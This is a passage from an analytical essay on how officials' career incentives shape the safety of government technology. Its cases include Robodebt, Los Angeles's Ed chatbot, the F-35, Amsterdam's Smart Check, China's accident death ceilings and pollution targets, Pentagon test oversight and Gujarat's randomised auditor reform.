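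Ignorance explains the 2014 proposal well, since the people who wrote it were not lawyers and seem to have believed that averaging was legal. It does not explain why officials deleted the word "averaging" after lawyers had objected to the practice, or why a manager stopped the written briefing on the pilot. The wish to please superiors explains those decisions better. The clearest evidence is that so many people behaved as if reporting bad news would hurt them, though none of the inquiries measured how much it would have.

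### Ed, the Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched an AI chatbot called Ed. It was meant to be a personal assistant for students that could, for example, direct them to mental health services, according to LAist. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, called it a "game changer". Three months later its supplier, a small company called AllHere, announced that its chief executive had left and that it had furloughed most of its staff. The district switched Ed off. It had already paid about $3 million of a five-year, $6 million contract, according to LA School Report.

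Carvalho had promoted the launch heavily and was the public face of the project, so most of the credit would have gone to him. It is less clear how much he decided himself. Fortune (2026) reports that he denied any personal role in choosing AllHere.

The warnings on record came from inside the supplier. Chris Whiteley, whom AllHere had laid off in April, alleged that the company had taken shortcuts with the security of student data. The district's inspector general interviewed him in July, after the shutdown. Carvalho told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the allegations disturbed him and that, if they were true, the company had broken its contract. He set up a task force to look into them.

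A longer pilot might have exposed such shortcuts, but it would not have revealed the supplier's financial problems, which ended the project. To find those, the district needed to check the company's accounts, and even that might have failed. Months after the collapse, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft. If she deceived investors about the business, as prosecutors allege, she could have deceived the district too.

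The known harm is small compared with Robodebt's. The district lost money and a service that students had just started to use, and nobody has shown that the company's handling of data harmed a student.

Carvalho kept his job for about 20 months after the shutdown. In February 2026 the FBI searched his home and the district's headquarters, and the district put him on paid leave. When Government Technology reported on the searches, prosecutors had not charged him and the warrants were sealed. He resigned on 21 June 2026. According to unnamed law enforcement sources cited by Education Week (2026), the investigation concerned, at least in part, his dealings with a subcontractor linked to the chatbot. His contract entitled him to at least 12 months' pay if the district dismissed him without cause, but it was unclear whether he would receive a settlement.

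*Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that experts on school leadership see the affair as a possible warning to other districts against adopting new technology too quickly. The warning is sensible, but the case is poor evidence that career incentives cause haste. If prosecutors are right about the founder, the supplier's deception better explains the collapse. If they were to prove improper financial dealings by an official, the case would be one of corruption. The career argument is more useful for explaining the launch, since a superintendent gets far more attention for unveiling a chatbot than for reading a supplier's accounts.

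### The F-35

In 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35. In 2006 auditors at the GAO warned that production would begin with less than 1% of flight testing complete. The Pentagon still signed the first production contract in 2007, partly because its planners expected computer simulation to find most of the faults before the aircraft flew.

Developmental tests, which check whether an aircraft works as designed, continued until 2018. In January of that year the GAO counted 966 unresolved deficiencies, including 111 in the more serious category, which covers threats to safety or an essential mission. Operational tests, which check whether the aircraft can do its job in combat, took until 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, after Lockheed had delivered more than 900 aircraft.

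Buying early meant repairing aircraft that had already been paid for. In 2013 the GAO calculated that the Pentagon would buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before developmental testing ended, and it reported an estimate of about $1.7 billion for rework on the first ten production contracts. The two figures cover roughly the same aircraft, so the rework came to about 3% of the price. That is not a disaster by itself, and a delay would also have cost money, because the armed forces would have had to keep older aircraft flying and the manufacturer would have had to pay for an idle factory. The rework estimate leaves out the time that new aircraft spent in repair depots and the limits on what the early ones could do.

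The GAO has written for decades about the incentives of the officers and civilians who manage such programmes. In 2000 it compared weapons programmes with private firms, where managers tested early to find faults while they were cheap to fix. In the Pentagon, a failed test could cost a programme its funding, so managers had a reason to postpone difficult tests and say little about the results. This adds a penalty to the multitasking problem, because measuring safety can itself hurt the manager.

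Short tenure adds to the problem. In 2008 the GAO examined 39 major programmes that had begun development since 2001 and found that managers stayed for an average of about 17 months, less than half as long as Pentagon policy required. Most F-35 managers stayed for two years or more, but the aircraft's development lasted about 17 years, and none of them was in charge from the first production contract to the end of testing.

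Charles Davis, then a brigadier general, ran the programme when the first production contract was signed. He left in 2009 and later became a lieutenant general and the senior uniformed officer in the Air Force's acquisition office. His deputy, David Heinz, succeeded him. In February 2010, when Heinz had been in charge for less than a year, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, dismissed him over the programme's rising costs and delays, and withheld $614 million in fees from Lockheed. Nothing shows that Davis was promoted for buying early, but the order of events fits the argument, because the penalty fell on whoever was in the post when the problems became undeniable.

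In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice". Christopher Bogdan, who took over the programme that December, had already complained publicly about the government's poor relationship with Lockheed. He held the post for more than four years, so speaking candidly at that stage did not end his career.

Other causes probably mattered more than career incentives in the original decision to order hundreds of aircraft. No single programme manager could make that decision, because senior Pentagon officials set the plan and Congress paid for it every year. Lockheed had suppliers in most American states, which gave members of Congress a reason to keep production going. Another cause was faith in simulation, which was an honest misjudgement. Career incentives better explain why managers did not push harder to slow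 the plan down once test results started arriving. The same question about incentives now applies to software, since the Pentagon publishes counts of staff who use AI tools.

### Why Amsterdam could stop

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the only one of the four cases in which officials tested a system on real applications, disliked the results and abandoned it. Comparing it with Robodebt helps to explain why the city could stop.

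| | Robodebt pilot, 2015 | Smart Check pilot, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,600 people | Nearly 1,600 applications |
| Main result | About 60% did not respond | Bias against women and Dutch nationals |
| Savings | Already in the national budget | A projection of €2.4 million a year |
| Who learned of the result | Staff, who withheld the written briefing from the department's head | The alderman and the city council |
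| What happened next | The scheme started on schedule | The city ended the project |

Timing explains the difference better than the amount of testing, since the Australian pilot was the larger of the two. The Australian government had already counted the savings in its budget, so a senior official who reported that most people did not respond would have been telling ministers that the budget was short. Amsterdam had not promised any savings, so the alderman could accept the result without breaking a commitment.

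After the model's first version showed bias, the team also checked the pilot's results for bias and compared them with caseworkers' decisions. If the team had measured only how many applications the model flagged, the pilot would have looked like a success, because the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did.

The city could stop at little cost because it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultants Deloitte, and its caseworkers were still there to take over. The Australian department, by contrast, had redesigned its checks around the scheme, and the Pentagon had no other new fighter to fill the F-35's planned role. A government that keeps the old process running during a pilot pays for both for a while, but it can still cancel the new one.

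Outsiders also knew about the project early enough to object. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had opposed the model, and council members asked questions about it. After the childcare benefits scandal, the launch rule made ending the project the safe choice for the alderman.

Self-interest and caution favoured the same decision, so Smart Check is weak evidence of virtue. It is better evidence that career incentives can promote safety when critics can see the system and know whom to blame. The drawback is that nobody will find out whether the extra year that the pilot's manager wanted would have fixed the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman, was still in the post in 2025.

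### What the choice of cases hides

Three of these cases are famous because something went wrong, which limits what they can show about how often career incentives cause harm. If 80% of all government projects were rushed and haste had no effect on whether they failed, 80% of the failures would still have been rushed, and the inquiries into them would name haste as a cause. Finding out whether haste matters requires comparing rushed and unhurried projects, including those that succeeded, but inquiries only examine failures.

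Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a legal warning that officials ignored looks decisive once a court has agreed with it. Departments receive many warnings, and some are wrong, so the inquiries probably overstate how obvious the dangers were at the time. Their accounts of what officials did with the warning, such as deleting a word from a cabinet paper, are more reliable.

The sample is also biased in the other direction. Robodebt sent letters to its victims, who complained, and the collapse of AllHere was impossible to hide. A model that ranks claimants might treat one group unfairly for years without anyone noticing. Looking only at failures where harm came to light therefore overstates the chance that the officials responsible will face consequences. Projects that officials dropped quietly, like the British welfare prototypes, also attract little attention, so Smart Check may be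 less unusual than it looks.

A fairer sample would come from a list compiled before the results were known. For example, researchers could pick 50 high-impact systems at random from the American inventory of AI uses and ask who approved each one, what tests those officials had seen and where they worked three years later.

The table scores the four cases against the argument's premises. The scores are judgements based on the evidence above, and "partly" means the premise held for some of the people or some of the time. Harm surfaced quickly in three of the four cases, but in Robodebt and Los Angeles officials still faced no consequences for years. Officials can therefore escape the consequences of harm by moving on, as the third premise assumes, but also by staying in post and keeping the harm quiet.

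| | Careers depend on others' judgement | Judges reward speed over safety | Harm comes too late to affect the career | Officials have discretion | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Ignorance of the law; ministers' views on welfare |
| Ed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Alleged fraud by the supplier's founder |
| F-35 | Yes | Yes, until about 2010 | Yes, for some managers | Partly | Faith in simulation; pressure from Congress and suppliers |
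| Smart Check | Yes | No | No | Yes | Fear of blame, which favoured stopping |

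## Making promotion depend on safety

A government that wants officials to take safety seriously could score them on harm as well as delivery, and refuse to promote those who score badly. China has tried this on a large scale since the early 2000s, for accidental deaths and for air and water pollution.

### The death ceilings

In January 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the provinces to report accidental deaths every quarter. A month later the national work safety agency gave each province "death ceilings" for the year, one for all accidental deaths and others for categories such as coal mining, railways, fires and road traffic. According to Fisman and Wang, the goal for the first year was to cut deaths by 2.5%. The agency published each province's deaths alongside its ceilings in *People's Daily*.

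The death ceilings worked like a veto target. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview published by the American Economic Association, Raymond Fisman gives the example of a provincial leader with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths. Reaching 1,300 would not harm the leader's career, but with 1,301 the leader would probably not get ahead.

Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8% a year, three times the pace of the original goal. However, the figures looked too low from the start. In the official numbers for 2005, Chinese workers died in accidents at almost the same rate as American ones, about 1.8 per 100,000, although Fisman says the true risk was more than ten times as high.

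Fisman and Wang looked for manipulation by dividing each province's deaths by its ceiling, so a province passed if its ratio was 1 or less. Officials can make accidents rarer but cannot control the exact number of deaths, so if they were reporting honestly, ratios of 0.99 and 1.01 should be about equally common. Fisman and Wang fitted one smooth curve to the number of cases below 1 and another to the number above it, then compared the heights of the two curves at 1. For total deaths, ratios just below the ceiling were about 15 times as common as ratios just above it. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

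Every category showed a similar break, though it was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide. At the end of September the ratios were still spread smoothly in every category except coal, so most of the distortion arose in the last three months of the year, when officials knew how close they were to their death limits.

Officials could use the seven-day rule to stay under the ceiling. They counted a death from a traffic accident as a road death if it came within seven days and as a natural death if it came later, so near the end of the year they had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week. Officials also had room to decide whether deaths at unlicensed firms counted. The safety agency stated in a 2007 note that they did, but the note had no legal force, and officials probably kept much of their freedom to classify deaths.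 Fisman thinks officials mostly reclassified deaths and does not claim that they hid bodies.

They also had a reason not to report too few deaths, because the agency based each new ceiling largely on the previous year's figure. A province that reported 10% fewer deaths could expect a ceiling about 5% lower the next year.

### How much of the fall was real?

Bunching does not prove that the whole improvement was false. Suppose a province with a ceiling of 1,300 cut deaths from 1,500 to 1,320 by making its mines safer, then reclassified another 20. It would report exactly 1,300 deaths, but 180 of the 200-death drop would be real. Fisman and Wang had no reliable data on industrial output or safety spending, so they could not separate real improvement from manipulation. They add that falling figures may have been enough for the central government if it mainly wanted to calm public anger.

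Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, tried to separate real reductions in deaths from underreporting by comparing deaths that officials could hide from one another with deaths they could not. Officials competing for the same posts have a reason to expose a rival's false figures, but can do so only if they can see the accidents. Using about 13,000 accident records from 2000 to 2005, Liu estimated that the death ceilings cut reported deaths by 33.8%. The whole fall came from sectors that rivals could not easily observe. Reported road deaths, which happen in public, did not fall significantly.

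This suggests that much of the early improvement was misreporting, but real safety work could also have brought improvements elsewhere before it did on the roads, because a government can close a dangerous mine much more easily than it can supervise every driver. Liu's estimate for all sectors also shrinks almost to zero in monthly data, perhaps because many months have no records. Road figures did not stay reliable for long, since Fisman and Wang found bunching in them too from 2005.

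Suttmeier (2023), in *Work Safety Regulation in China*, reviews a book by the political scientist Jie Gao, who judges the ceilings more favorably. Gao found impressive reductions in work-related deaths, though progress was slower in coal mining, construction, transport and fires. Gao also found cover-ups and false data. The central government dropped the national system in 2016 without explaining why.

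### No safety, no promotion

A governor cannot inspect every factory, and the city officials who could had little to lose if the province exceeded its ceiling. From 2005, some provinces therefore passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made local officials' promotion depend on meeting their own area's share of the ceiling. Guangdong was first, and by June 2015, 20 of the 31 provinces had such rules.

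Fisman and Wang compared provinces before and after they adopted the rules. Provinces without the rules exceeded a ceiling in 19% of cases, and the rules were associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points, or roughly half. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

If the effect is real, local officials may have enforced safety law more strictly once their own careers were at stake. They may also have become more willing to help manipulate the figures, because they now wanted low death counts as much as their superiors did. The rules made it rarer for provinces to exceed their death ceilings but did not change how far below the ceiling the other provinces were, which fits either explanation. Provinces that beat their growth targets were also less likely to exceed their death ceilings. This is surprising if safety slows growth, but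 the same officials may have been good at producing whatever figures their superiors wanted.

Company records give better evidence that the rules saved lives. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers listed Chinese firms in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. It counts a firm as connected if one of its top executives had been a vice-mayor of its city or held a higher post. Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other firms. After adjustment for size, industry and other differences, the rate was still two to three times as high. Inspectors seem to have left connected firms alone, since the press reported no major safety violations at them in years without a death.

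In provinces that adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules during those years, the death rate afterwards was 86% lower at connected firms and 30% lower at others. Deaths were falling everywhere, but after allowing for that trend, Fisman and Wang found that the rules removed almost all of the excess deaths at connected firms and had little effect at others. The rules gave regulators a reason to stand up to powerful companies, because their promotion now depended on keeping deaths down.

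These figures come from company disclosures and accident records, not the provincial totals that officials were trying to keep down, so they are less likely to reflect manipulation. But the comparison is not a clean experiment, because provinces chose whether and when to adopt the rules, and those with more coal mining were more likely to do so. The rules may also have had a side effect. In provinces that adopted them, connected firms were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to be fined for pollution, while elsewhere there was no such gap. Fisman and Wang suspect that firms that could no longer use their influence to avoid safety rules used it to avoid environmental ones.

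### When one accident ends a career

In 2018 most provinces made the penalty harsher, so that a single major accident, one that killed at least three people, automatically barred the responsible officials from promotion. *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a 2025 working paper by Yi Chen, Li-An Zhou and colleagues on what officials in 276 cities did in the four weeks after such an accident.

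Before 2018, an accident hurt an official's chances of promotion but did not rule it out, and officials tried to make up for it. They registered 9.7% more new firms and issued 2.8% more environmental penalties. Some of this was for show, as the new firms had less capital than usual, but sulphur dioxide emissions from monitored factories also fell. Younger mayors and those with better prospects responded most. From 2018, an accident ruled out promotion whatever else an official did, so the extra effort disappeared.

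Major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022, and SCCEI credits the veto. But the study examines how officials behave after an accident, so it doesn't show why accidents became rarer. Part of the decline may be due to pandemic restrictions, which closed many workplaces in 2022, or to underreporting, since a harsher penalty gives officials more reason to record three deaths as two.

Clean air targets show what happens when the penalty is graduated. *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) studied cities that had to reach a minimum number of days with acceptable air each year. If the minimum is 250, a city passes on its 250th good day and can no longer pass once it has had 116 bad days. Automatic monitors publish the readings, so everyone knows when either day comes.

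From 2015 to 2019, air quality worsened as soon as a city was sure to pass, because officials gained nothing by exceeding the target. It improved after a city was sure to fail, because the risk of punishment rose with the size of the failure. Officials under more pressure to produce growth let air quality worsen more once passing was certain and improved it less once failure was certain.

A government that applied the 2018 veto to AI would have the same problem. If one serious data leak ended a mayor's hopes of promotion, the mayor would have no career reason to check the city's other systems afterwards. If the government set a pass mark instead, such as 20 safety tests a year, an official who finished them by October would have no career reason to run another in November.

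### Targets for pollution

Pollution targets give the clearest evidence that governments can redirect officials' ambition. China's plan for 2001–2005 was vague about how superiors would assess leaders' environmental performance, according to *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, while the plan for 2006–2010 tied promotion to it. The later plan aimed to cut national sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% from their 2005 level, and Stoerk (2017) notes that the central government gave the provinces widely varying shares of this cut.

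*Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) compares cities in a zone with strict sulphur rules with other cities, before and after a change in how officials were evaluated. Under the new system, both emissions and economic growth fell significantly. City leaders were willing to give up some growth when their assessments made it worthwhile. This is the trade-off in the multitasking model, but here the reward increased for the task that officials had neglected.

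Leaders also seem to have been right that cutting pollution would help them win promotion, at least in counties. Wu and Cao (2021), in *Greening the career incentive structure for local officials in China*, measured pollution from 2001 to 2014 with satellite data, which local officials could not falsify. They used wind and weather conditions to separate the effect of pollution from other influences on promotion. County Party secretaries and county heads who reduced air pollution were more likely to be promoted, but city and provincial secretaries who did so were not. Economic growth also seems to matter most for promotion in counties.

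*Gloomy future, gloomy sky* (2024) reports that sulphur dioxide emissions rose in cities whose Party secretaries had lost their connections in a change of power, and attributes the rise to the secretaries' slim remaining chances of promotion.

The improvements were uneven because officials could choose where to make them. Maurel and Pernet found that the fall in sulphur emissions came from private firms, and that industries dominated by state-owned firms responded 42% less. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China*, found that for every 1% cut the government required of a city region, emissions fell by 0.71% less in rural counties than in urban ones, and illness was 0.35% more common.

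In 2003, China's central government began linking local leaders' promotion to readings from river monitoring stations, which detect only pollution from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared polluting factories just upstream of a station with those just downstream. The upstream factories released at least 57% less organic pollution, and their productivity was at least 24% lower because they had to spend money on cleaning up. These gaps did not exist before 2003 and appeared mainly in cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion.

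The gap was especially large at automated stations, where staff could not alter the readings. Better measurement stopped officials from falsifying the numbers, but they then cleaned the water only where it would affect the readings. Average readings improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, but since they came from the same stations, they probably overstate how much cleaner the rivers became. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) mentions a city government that ordered a list of polluting firms to close temporarily in December 2017 and made their reopening depend on the readings at three stations.

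### What a safety measure needs

China's targets worked best when the harm was countable, frequent, attributable to the official and hard to hide. When officials cannot count a harm, their superiors rely on impressions, as they probably did with air pollution before 2006. When a harm is rare, meeting the target depends on luck. When others cause it, superiors reward or punish the wrong person. When officials can hide it, they may alter the records instead of reducing the harm.

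Even death counts vary by chance. The average province in Fisman and Wang's data reported about 2,960 accidental deaths a year. If accidents were independent, chance alone would typically move that total by about 54 in either direction. A 2.5% cut is 74 deaths, only slightly more than that, although four such cuts in a row would be easy to distinguish from chance. Coal mining averaged 125 deaths, so a 2.5% cut is three deaths, well within the typical chance variation of about 11.

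The table applies the four conditions to three harms from government AI. The entries are judgements that assume a city or agency is responsible for the system.

| | Wrongful benefit decision | Data leak | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable | Yes, if someone checks the decisions again | Partly, since one leak can expose ten people or a million | Yes |
| Frequent | Yes | Not in a single agency | No |
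| Attributable | Mostly | Partly, since suppliers often hold the data | Partly |
| Hard to hide | Only if outsiders choose which decisions to check | No | Yes |

Wrongful decisions are the most promising safety measure to use in promotions. Suppose a city uses AI to help decide 20,000 claims a year, and reviewers check 400 of them at random. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the reviewers will find 20 errors, give or take four. If haste has doubled the error rate, they will find about 40, a difference that is easy to detect. A department that chose its own sample could avoid the difficult cases, so the reviewers should be independent, perhaps auditors the government assigns at random.

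Complaints would be a much worse measure. Most people in the Robodebt pilot never replied, so a target based on the number of disputed debts would have made the scheme look better than it was. Officials could also reclassify errors, as they did with road deaths. For example, they could record a wrongly rejected claim as one with missing documents.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 40% of claimants in a group that makes up one in 20, and 3% of all other claimants. The overall error rate is just under 5%, so an official with a 5% ceiling would pass. The city would need a separate ceiling for each group, with enough cases in the sample to measure that group's error rate. Errors also count in the year they occur, so a new official could fail because of a system that a predecessor launched.

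Data leaks are hard to score because an agency that monitors its systems closely will discover more of them than one that does not. Scoring officials on known leaks therefore penalises the careful ones. It would be safer to score how quickly they disclose a leak. China seems to be moving in this direction on accidents, where concealment is still a problem more than 20 years after the ceilings began. Caixin's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026) reports that local authorities often withhold the findings of accident investigations, including those on a fatal 2024 school fire in Henan, which came out almost two years late. The emergency ministry plans to make openness part of local performance reviews.

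### A record of zero

A rare catastrophe, such as an AI system that fails during a major emergency and causes hundreds of deaths, would be easy to count and hard to hide. But almost every official, careful or not, would have none on their record.

Suppose a careful city has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a catastrophe each year, and a reckless one has a 1 in 100 chance. Over five years, the careful city has a 99.5% chance of a clean record, and the reckless one has a 95.1% chance. A superior who began by thinking a city equally likely to be careful or reckless would learn almost nothing from five clean years, since the chance that it was careful would rise only from 50% to 51%. It would take about 300 clean years to be 95% sure that the annual risk was below 1 in 100.

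One year of data from 300 cities would provide the same evidence only if the cities' risks were similar and independent. If they had all bought the same software, one hidden fault could affect them all at once, so a year without incidents would be much weaker evidence of safety.

Vetoing promotion after a catastrophe does not solve this. Suppose careful officials have a 20% chance of promotion if there is no catastrophe in the five years, and no chance if there is one. Allowing for that risk, their overall chance is 19.9%. Recklessness makes a catastrophe ten times as likely, but a reckless official needs only a 21% chance of promotion without one to match the careful official's overall chance. If launching early raises the chance without a catastrophe to 25%, the reckless official's overall chance is 23.8%. When there is no usable measure of safety, the equal-compensation result favours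 weakening the reward for speed.

Governments can instead count the conditions that make a disaster more likely, which are much more common than disasters. *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (Jiang, 2026) reports that 22 central task forces evaluated local safety work across China in 2025 and found more than 17,000 hazards, including 585 that could cause a major accident. Because central inspectors found these hazards, local officials could not keep the count low by failing to look for them.

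Inspectors of government AI could likewise count systems that went live without required tests, agents that acted without permission, and emergency services that had never practised working without the software. These counts are useful only if they predict disasters. Factory inspectors know that a blocked fire exit makes a fire deadlier, but inspectors of AI have much less experience to show them which faults come before a catastrophe. A city could therefore correct every fault on the list and still miss one that leads to a disaster.

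## Independent checks, later accountability and other changes to incentives

Counting untested systems helps only if those counting can investigate freely and report their findings without harming their careers, which testers who work for the official launching the system often can't do.

Under the launch rule, the ministry official with an adoption target gained 2 by launching, half of it from not seeming to lag. The expected loss was only 0.3, which is a 10% chance of failure multiplied by a 30% chance of the failure being traced to the official and a career loss of 10. Governments can try to change these payoffs and probabilities, or they can give the decision to someone else.

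### The Pentagon's test office

In 1983 Congress created an office to oversee tests of whether weapons work in combat, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Officers who run a weapons programme therefore do not control what Congress hears about it, and a manager finds it harder to claim later that nobody knew of a fault.

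The office reports on weapons but does not decide whether to buy them. It existed throughout the F-35's development, and the Pentagon still bought hundreds of the aircraft before testing ended.

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that some of the office's work was redundant and affected the Pentagon's "ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

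The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, before the cuts, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, but the lawmakers' letter gives a starting figure of 126. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. According to the GAO findings quoted in the letter, the remaining staff took on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months, because the order had ended the support of the contractor that held it.

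GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. It was also concerned that the armed services might be using a faster purchasing route to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route. By the end of July its public reports had disappeared from its website, as *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also describes. Without access to those reports, outsiders will find it harder to show that an official ignored a warning.

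No one has traced a weapon's failure to the cuts, but it is too early to expect that. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety, because the armed services still run their own tests.

Congress had good reason to create the office because it funds weapons programmes but does not manage them. A defence secretary who wanted speed was later able to cut the office's staff by about two-thirds with a memo. Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

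An evaluator with the power to block launches would have more influence, but might block too many. An evaluator who got no credit for a launch and some of the blame for a failure would refuse every system, however small the risk. The FDA, which can block drugs, was criticized for excessive caution until Congress set deadlines for its reviews.

### Reviewers inside American agencies

Civilian agencies have a weaker check on high-impact AI. The White House budget office's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires them to test such systems before launch and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs.

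The reviewer cannot stop the launch, but the signature shows who made the decision. Even if people were then certain to trace a failure to the ministry official, the expected loss would rise only to 1, half of the official's gain from launching.

The reviewer also works for the same agency head as the people under review. Each agency's chief AI officer sets up the review process and can waive the safety requirements, and must also promote the use of AI. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk called these officers "change agents and AI advocates". Holmstrom and Milgrom advised giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, but the chief AI officer has both.

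Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the systems that did not. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which covers 28 agencies, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the safety fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use and withdrew four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The threat of having to switch systems off seems to have worked in these agencies, although a completed form does not show that the testing was good.

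The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from both of the deployed uses that had it, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. These decisions may have been right, since the Energy Department's uses included Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Homeland Security had published no update, although its agents use an app that identifies people from photographs.

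Agencies almost never asked for a waiver, possibly because they must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days but have to hand over their reasons for a "not high-impact" label only if OMB asks.

### Auditors whom the audited do not choose

The best evidence on reviewers' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

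Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for 233 plants chosen at random, and left another 240 as they were. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
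- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old-style audits wrongly reported that a plant met the limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

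Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for it. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

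Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some weaker evidence, not based on the random comparison, that paying for accuracy helped.

Government departments often choose and pay the people who evaluate their AI, as Gujarat's plants did with their emissions auditors. In the Robodebt case, the department hired PwC, and the department's head was able to stop the consultants from delivering a critical report. A government copying Gujarat's reform would assign evaluators at random from an approved list, pay them from a central budget, and have them report to the national auditor. If a second team repeated one evaluation in five, the 445 high-impact uses in the American inventory would need 89 repeats.

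AI is harder to audit than chimney emissions, though, because honest evaluators can disagree about what counts as unfair treatment, as Amsterdam and the journalists did over Smart Check. Two engineers measuring emissions with the same instrument should get nearly the same reading.

Gujarat adopted only part of the design. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it took effect only in January 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant. But by 2019 nobody was repeating readings at the plants, and officials only read through the audit reports. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or resistance from existing auditors. Without the repeat readings, nobody can tell whether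 the auditors are still honest.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but changed nothing. Gujarat differed because farmers there had sued over pollution and a court had ordered the audits. Unlike the state government, the court did not benefit from industrial growth.

### Automatic monitors

A government can also automate measurement. China did this for city air pollution, replacing readings that local officials could alter with monitors that send their data automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine airborne particles, just before and just after each city made the change. Reported pollution jumped by 35% at once and stayed higher. Since actual pollution doesn't rise that much overnight, officials must have been underreporting it.

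The estimated jump was positive in more than 70% of the cities, according to the American Economic Association, so the problem extended beyond a few cities. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often. They had apparently been buying too few because they trusted the old figures.

The Chinese leadership wanted these monitors because they could show what local officials were hiding. Leaders seem less likely to install something similar to watch themselves. An AI equivalent would send records straight to an auditor, such as how many claims a system stopped and how many decisions staff later reversed. These records would be hard to falsify but incomplete, since the count of reversed decisions would leave out claimants who gave up. Officials might also take care only with what the records cover, as Chinese cities cleaned up the factories upstream of their river monitors.

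### Liability that follows the official

Even honest measurement comes too late if the official has already left the post. China addresses this by auditing officials when they leave. These exit audits began with public money, and since 2018 they have also covered land, water, forests and other natural resources. Rules issued in 2015 go further and make officials liable for life for serious environmental damage, even if they have since moved, been promoted or retired.

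Lifelong liability for AI would raise the chance that the official is held responsible for a failure. If that chance rose from 30% to 90%, the ministry official's expected loss would triple to 0.9. The gains would still be 2, so the official would launch. The official would decide against launching only if the career loss also rose from 10 to more than 22.

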